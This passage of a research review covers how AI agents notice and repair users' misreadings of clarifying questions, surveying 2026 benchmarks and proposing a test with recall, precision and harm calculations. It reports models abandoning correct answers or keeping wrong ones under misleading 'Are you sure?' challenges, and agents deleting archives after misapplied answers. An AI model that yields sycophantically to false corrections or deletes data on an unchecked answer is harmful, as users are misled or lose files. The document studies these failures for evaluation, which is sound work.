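Corrections helped the models a lot, but people still did better. The training method also mattered. By default, the models learned to reproduce the whole conversation, including the robot's mistake. Training them to produce only the final answer raised LLaVA's accuracy after corrections from 44% to 54% on the full test, and another model's from 26% to 47%. These results are out of date for leading models, but developers who train an agent on conversations that contain misread questions could run into the same problem.

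A model also has to judge whether a correction is right. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models about 5,100 maths problems, roughly half of which had no solution. They followed each answer with a challenge such as "Are you sure?" or "Shouldn't it be 36?", in which the suggested number was always misleading. The problem was either a mistake by the model or a challenge to a correct answer, and never a user's misreading.

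GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its correct answers to solvable problems, but also more than 70% of its wrong ones. A smaller model based on DeepSeek-R1 changed 31% to 43% of its correct answers, depending on the challenge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its answers to solvable problems, but after the misleading suggestion it answered 36 to 1,127 of the 2,600 problems that had no solution.

Both tendencies could cause trouble after a misread question. Suppose the agent rightly suspects that the user wants to keep the archived projects, but the user, still misreading "exclude", replies "I already told you no." An agent that gives in too easily will delete the projects. A stubborn one may stick to its reading of the first answer even after the user explains what they meant.

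### When people work from a model's instructions

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1 in a setup where either could misunderstand the other. A "helper" saw a target pattern of four pieces and described it to a "worker", who had 24 pieces to choose from, many of them similar. Half of the people were helpers and half were workers, with GPT-4.1 in the other role. In half of the pairs, the helper could also see what the worker had built so far.

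Pairs solved more puzzles when the helper could see the worker's progress. In earlier research with two people, pairs without this shared view compensated by checking more often what the other meant. Pairs with GPT-4.1 instead made fewer clarifications and repairs when they lacked the shared view. The helper could no longer see when something had gone wrong, and neither side checked enough to find out.

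GPT-4.1 also failed to retain corrections. When it was the worker, one person told it to rotate a piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, it placed the same piece without rotating it, and the person had to repeat the correction. Similarly, a user who has explained what they took "exclude" to mean might later be asked the same confusing question.

The researchers tested only GPT-4.1, which is no longer current, with ten people for each combination of role and view. But one exchange closely resembles the case of an agent whose user has doubts about its question. GPT-4.1, as the helper, told a person where to put a piece, and the person asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see their progress and moved on to the next piece. It could have asked the person to describe what was on the board.

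## Measuring detection with users who misread

To measure how often an agent notices that a user has misread its question, a developer needs a test in which some users misread. Recent tests of clarifying questions mostly use a language model to play the user, and their designers try to make its answers correct. An agent can therefore accept every answer in such a test without lowering its score.

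### Users who never misread

Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, trained two small models to ask for clarification when a question about a company's finances was ambiguous. GPT-4o played the user and had, for each ambiguous question, a prepared clarifying question and its correct answer. If the trained model's question meant the same as the prepared one, GPT-4o gave the prepared answer. Otherwise, it replied "irrelevant".

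This leaves out users who interpret the question in a different but sensible way and answer that version. GPT-4o was also unlikely to misinterpret an unclear question, because it had access to the intended question.

The two models still did badly. After training, they asked for clarification on about 70% of ambiguous questions, but when they asked, one got the final answer right 28% of the time and the other 18%. Su and Healey conclude that the models had trouble using the user's reply, though they note that a model may also have asked the wrong thing. Real users who sometimes misread would presumably lower accuracy further.

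Other tests make similar assumptions. In *ClarEval* (2026), which tests coding agents, the simulated user is a lookup table. If the agent asks about order, for example, the reply is "Sort it descending." In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, simulated users with ambiguous requests say "That is irrelevant" if their background information doesn't answer the assistant's question. The user in *ToolTurns* (2026) reveals missing details, such as dates and locations, as the agent asks for them.

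Some quality checks would reject a user who misreads. *ARGUS* (2026) includes a rubric that fails simulated users if they mix up the details of two things or say "yes" to a leading question that contains a wrong detail, though real people do both. The audit in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) recorded which of the user's hidden requirements each answer revealed, so it would treat a false answer caused by a misreading as one that revealed nothing.

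Simulated users who answer correctly are useful, especially in training. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for asking questions whose answers turn out to be useful. When a very small model played the user, only one of the eight replies the researchers checked matched what the user was supposed to want. The model trained with this simulated user asked about fewer of the ambiguous requests. A somewhat larger simulator got all eight replies right and did not cause this problem. Developers who add misreadings to training therefore need to reward the agent for checking suspicious answers, or it may learn that asking is pointless.

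### Users who make other mistakes

She, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The First Step of Decision Making*, tested an agent that turns a manager's description of a business problem into a mathematical model. The descriptions contained errors, such as a wrong budget, and the agent could question a simulated user to correct them. For 323 descriptions, the agent needed information that only the user had. She and colleagues ran each of these under six conditions and didn't tell the agent which one applied:

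| The user's first reply | What happens if the agent asks again | Descriptions fully corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | No need to ask again | 296 of 323 |
| Incomplete | The user supplies the rest | 295 |
| From memory, without a reliable source | The user looks it up | 296 |
| From an outdated or mismatched record | The user finds the right record | 291 |
| Two conflicting claims | The user says which is current | 287 |
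| The information is unavailable | It stays unavailable | None possible |

In the last condition, the agent correctly referred all 323 cases to a person.

The mismatched record comes closest to a misreading. A user who reads out last year's budget acts much like one who misunderstood which year the agent meant. But the simulated user names the record it used, which gives the agent a clue, and it is designed to find the right record later. The agent also labels each question with the facts it concerns, and the simulated user responds only to those facts, so the question's wording can't mislead it. She et al. also didn't check with real people whether the conversations were realistic.

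*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used records of real interactions to identify five kinds of user fault: ambiguous instructions, contradictions, irrelevant information, changes of subject, and tests of the limits of the agent's knowledge. Misreading the agent's question isn't on the list. Performance fell by 20.8% on average across faults in both users and software tools. The paper names contradictions as the most harmful user fault, although in its retail tasks ambiguous instructions lowered every listed model's performance more.

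An answer to a misread question can contradict something the user said earlier, so these results are somewhat relevant to misreadings. But the program that generates the faults must leave every task solvable. If a user takes a question to mean its opposite and the agent can't ask again, no agent can reliably succeed. A test of misreadings therefore has to let the agent discover the user's true preference by checking after a misleading first answer.

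In Chen, Trivedi and colleagues' *AppWorld-UL* (2026), agents attempted 516 tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Spotify. The best agent completed 48.6% of them. The simulated user has a short list of questions with prepared answers. When the agent asks something, a language model matches it to a question on the list and gives the prepared answer in its own words. If none matches, it says something like "Please decide it yourself". Chen and colleagues checked 312 replies and found only four wrong.

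They also found that agents sometimes asked several questions at once and applied the answers to the wrong ones. For example, an agent might ask whether to delete the log files and whether to delete the archive, get the answers "yes" and "no", and swap them. The user loses the archive, as in the clean-up case, but here the user understood both questions and the agent made the mistake. Chen and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Asking one question at a time would prevent it, but wouldn't help a user who misreads "exclude".

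Developers could adapt this simulated user to create misreadings. It records which question on its list it has matched to the agent's, so they could make it match the wrong one on purpose. It would then truthfully answer a question the agent hadn't asked, and the record would show which question that was.

Two other tests include difficult users but no misreadings. Some of the simulated programmers in *UserSWE* (2026) have a misconception about what is causing a bug. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, searched for user behavior that makes agents fail, such as giving very little information. They excluded conversations in which the simulated user departed from its assigned goal or facts.

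Xie and colleagues had reason to be strict, because the simulated user had made an error critical to the task in 28% of the 872 conversations they examined from an earlier benchmark. Accidental errors like these make it hard to tell whether the agent or the simulator is to blame for a failure. When the misreading is deliberate, researchers know what the simulated user wanted and how it read the question, so they can score the agent's response instead of discarding the conversation.

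### Adding misunderstandings to existing dialogues

Steindl, Schäfer and Ludwig (2024), in *CoPrUS*, added users' misunderstandings to existing conversations. They started with MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 typed dialogues in which people book things like hotels and trains, and altered nearly 1,900 of them. About a fifth of the altered dialogues got a misunderstanding, and the rest got a non-understanding or a loosely related question.

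For each misunderstanding, a language model writes a message in which the user belatedly notices the problem and asks about it, then a reply in which the system clears it up. The original dialogue then continues unchanged. A second language model scores each new message from 1 to 5, and the program keeps the first version that scores at least 4. If none of ten attempts reaches 4, it uses the highest-scoring one.

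The user's new message sometimes didn't fit what they had apparently understood earlier in the conversation. We would expect this from the method, because the original user understood the system and the earlier turns therefore show no sign of the misunderstanding described in the new message.

For a silent misreading, the changes would have to begin earlier. Suppose a booking system asks "What time do you want the train for?", meaning the departure time. The user takes it to mean the arrival time and says "10:00". To turn a normal dialogue into this one, researchers would have to:

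- rewrite the user's answer so that it follows from the misreading
- leave out the message in which the user notices the problem, and the system's explanation
- rewrite the later turns, because the system would now offer different trains
- record both what the user wants (to arrive by 10:00) and what the system would normally infer (to leave at 10:00)

CoPrUS keeps the original labels because its added messages don't change what the user wants. A system that accepted the misread "10:00" would look correct if the only label were a 10:00 departure.

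Rewritten dialogues could show whether a model notices something wrong at a given point, but not whether it would put things right, because the user in a finished transcript can't respond to a new question. Steindl and colleagues tested whether training on the altered dialogues made models worse at ordinary tasks, and found almost no difference. They didn't measure recovery from errors.

### A direct test

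A test of detection and repair needs a user who can reply. It could work like this:

1. Decide what the user wants, such as keeping the archived projects.
2. Assign a reading of the agent's question, either the intended one or another meaning that the words can have.
3. Work out the answer from the preference and the reading, using a fixed rule.
4. Have a language model put the answer into words, sometimes with a reason and sometimes without.
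5. Show the agent the conversation, but not the preference or the reading.
6. Let the agent act or ask again. The user keeps the same reading unless the agent explains the word, rewords the question or states what will happen.
7. Compare the final result with what the user wanted.

The fixed rule in the third step prevents the language model from answering correctly by default. The researchers also need to decide in advance which checks can change the user's interpretation of the question, and simply repeating it shouldn't be one of them.

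Most users should understand the question, since an agent that meets nothing but misreadings could do well by reversing every answer. The test should also include users who give the same surprising answer and mean it:

| Question and answer | A user who misread the question | A user who meant the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Should I exclude the archived projects?" "No" | Takes "exclude" to mean "clear out" and wants to keep them | Wants them deleted |
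| "Is the old database still in use?" "No" | Is thinking of the backup | Knows that nobody uses last year's database |
| "May I overwrite existing files?" "Yes" | Means only this once | Is happy for the agent to do it from now on |

If the two conversations are identical up to this point, any rule based on them will flag both or neither, so its recall on such pairs will equal its false-alarm rate. These pairs can't measure detection, but they show what the agent does when it can't tell whether a user has misread its question. For example, it should check with both users before deleting an archive.

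Other pairs should contain a clue. One user might say "No, I still need them" and the other "No, they're all backed up". A good agent would ask about the first answer and usually accept the second.

If every agent asks the same prepared questions, researchers can compare the agents fairly and choose the alternative readings in advance. But this gives no credit to an agent that would have prevented the misreading by asking a clearer question, such as "Keep the archived projects or delete them?" A second version of the test could let agents write their own questions and have people or another model list the ways a user could misread them. If they find none, the simulated user should answer correctly.

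### What to measure

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Recall | The share of misread answers that the agent flags |
| False-alarm rate | The share of sound answers that it flags |
| Precision | The share of its flags that are right |
| Turns to repair | The messages between the misread answer and the point at which the agent has the right preference |
| Final outcome | Whether the result is what the user wanted, and how much harm any mistake does |
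| User burden | The extra questions, reading and time, including for users who had answered correctly |

Precision depends heavily on how common misreadings are. Suppose users misread 5% of questions, and an agent detects misreadings with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. Of 1,000 answers, 50 are misreadings, and the agent flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950. Of its 135 flags, 40 are correct, a precision of about 30%.

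The same agent would look much better in a test with more misreadings:

| Share of answers that are misreadings | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 89% |

Researchers may need a high share of misreadings to get enough cases, but they should then recalculate precision for the share they expect in practice. In this example, the agent would need to reduce its false-alarm rate to about 4% for half of its flags to be right.

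A precision of 30% can be acceptable if the misreadings would do enough harm. On the earlier scale, where a check counts as 1 unit of harm to the user, the 135 checks add up to 135 units. If each of the 40 misreadings would have destroyed something worth 100 units, catching them all prevents 4,000 units of harm. If each would only have moved files to a recycle bin, a harm of 2 units, catching them all prevents 80 units, which is less than the harm done by the checks.

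The number of turns can mislead if researchers count only the misreadings that the agent eventually repaired, because an agent that fixes the easy cases quickly and misses the rest would look fast. In She and colleagues' test, the agent declared itself finished within two rounds of questions in 99% of the repairable cases, but only 91% of the descriptions were correct.

An agent can also correct one thing and damage another. When She and colleagues relaxed the instructions that told the agent to preserve the rest of the description, it recovered 99% of the missing facts but got only 84% of the descriptions right. The measure of the final outcome should therefore cover everything the agent changed, which in the clean-up test would include the log files as well as the archive.

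Researchers should also run the test more than once. Over five runs of the same 150 repairable cases, She and colleagues' standard agent corrected between 87% and 99% of the descriptions. A difference of a few points between two agents in a single run would therefore be little evidence that one is better.

### Do simulated users misread the way people do?

Simulated users may give up a mistake too easily. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, asked seven language models to play students who had made a mistake in maths. A simulated teacher then explained the actual mistake, explained a different one, or just said that the answer was wrong. A realistic student should benefit mainly from an explanation of the actual mistake.

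The models mostly corrected themselves whatever the teacher said. On one set of arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters switched to the right answer 91% of the time when the teacher explained the actual mistake, 89% when the teacher explained a different mistake, and 73% when the teacher said only that the answer was wrong. A small Qwen model scored 94%, 93% and 92% in the same three cases. Asking the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference.

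These were misconceptions rather than misread questions, and the models were given only the student's wrong answer, not the faulty reasoning behind it. A simulated user told exactly how to misread "exclude" might keep to that misreading more consistently. But if it drops the misreading too easily, useless checks will look effective in a test. Asking "Are you sure?" would seem to work as well as explaining the word, even though a real user who had misread it would probably just say yes.

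Researchers could check for this in the same way, by having the agent respond to a misread "No" with an explanation of "exclude", an explanation of "archived", or the question "Are you sure?" The simulated user should change its answer mainly after the explanation of "exclude". Do and colleagues measure this as the correction rate after the relevant explanation minus the average rate after the other two responses. A score near zero means the content of the feedback hardly matters. Training raised the score by up to 0.56, so developers may be able to fix the problem.

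Results also depend on which model plays the user. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5.4 play a telecoms customer and found a set of instructions for it that lowered an agent's score by 25.3 percentage points. The same instructions lowered the score by only 4.3 and 4.9 points when two other models played the customer. A test of misreadings should therefore use more than one model as the user.

Simulated users may also say too much. In PersonaCUABench, they added details to most of their answers, which could give an agent clues it wouldn't get from someone who just clicks "No". A language model asked to invent misreadings may also choose ones no person would make, or miss the most common ones.

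The best way to test detection is to give people fictional scenarios, as Schober and colleagues did in their survey experiments. Half the participants might read that a client will need the archived projects in March, and the other half that they promised the client they would erase those projects. The agent then asks everyone its question about excluding the projects. Researchers know what each participant should want, so they can tell who answered wrongly. The scenario must not use the word "exclude", because that could teach participants what it means.

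A wrong answer might still be a slip or a sign that the person has forgotten the scenario. Researchers can ask participants at the end what they took the question to mean and what the scenario told them to do with the projects. They shouldn't ask earlier, because that would make people read later questions more carefully.

Such a study would need many participants. If 5% of people misread a question, 400 people would produce about 20 misreadings. An agent that caught 16 of them would have a measured recall of 80%, but its true recall could easily be from 58% to 92%. Researchers could save money by using questions that people often misread, or by using the human study mainly to make the simulated users more realistic. The simulated users could copy the readings people choose, how often they explain their answers, and which checks change their minds.

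People also have less reason to be careful with fictional files than with their own. A bonus for ending up with the right files would help, but it wouldn't fully reproduce the fear of losing a year's work.
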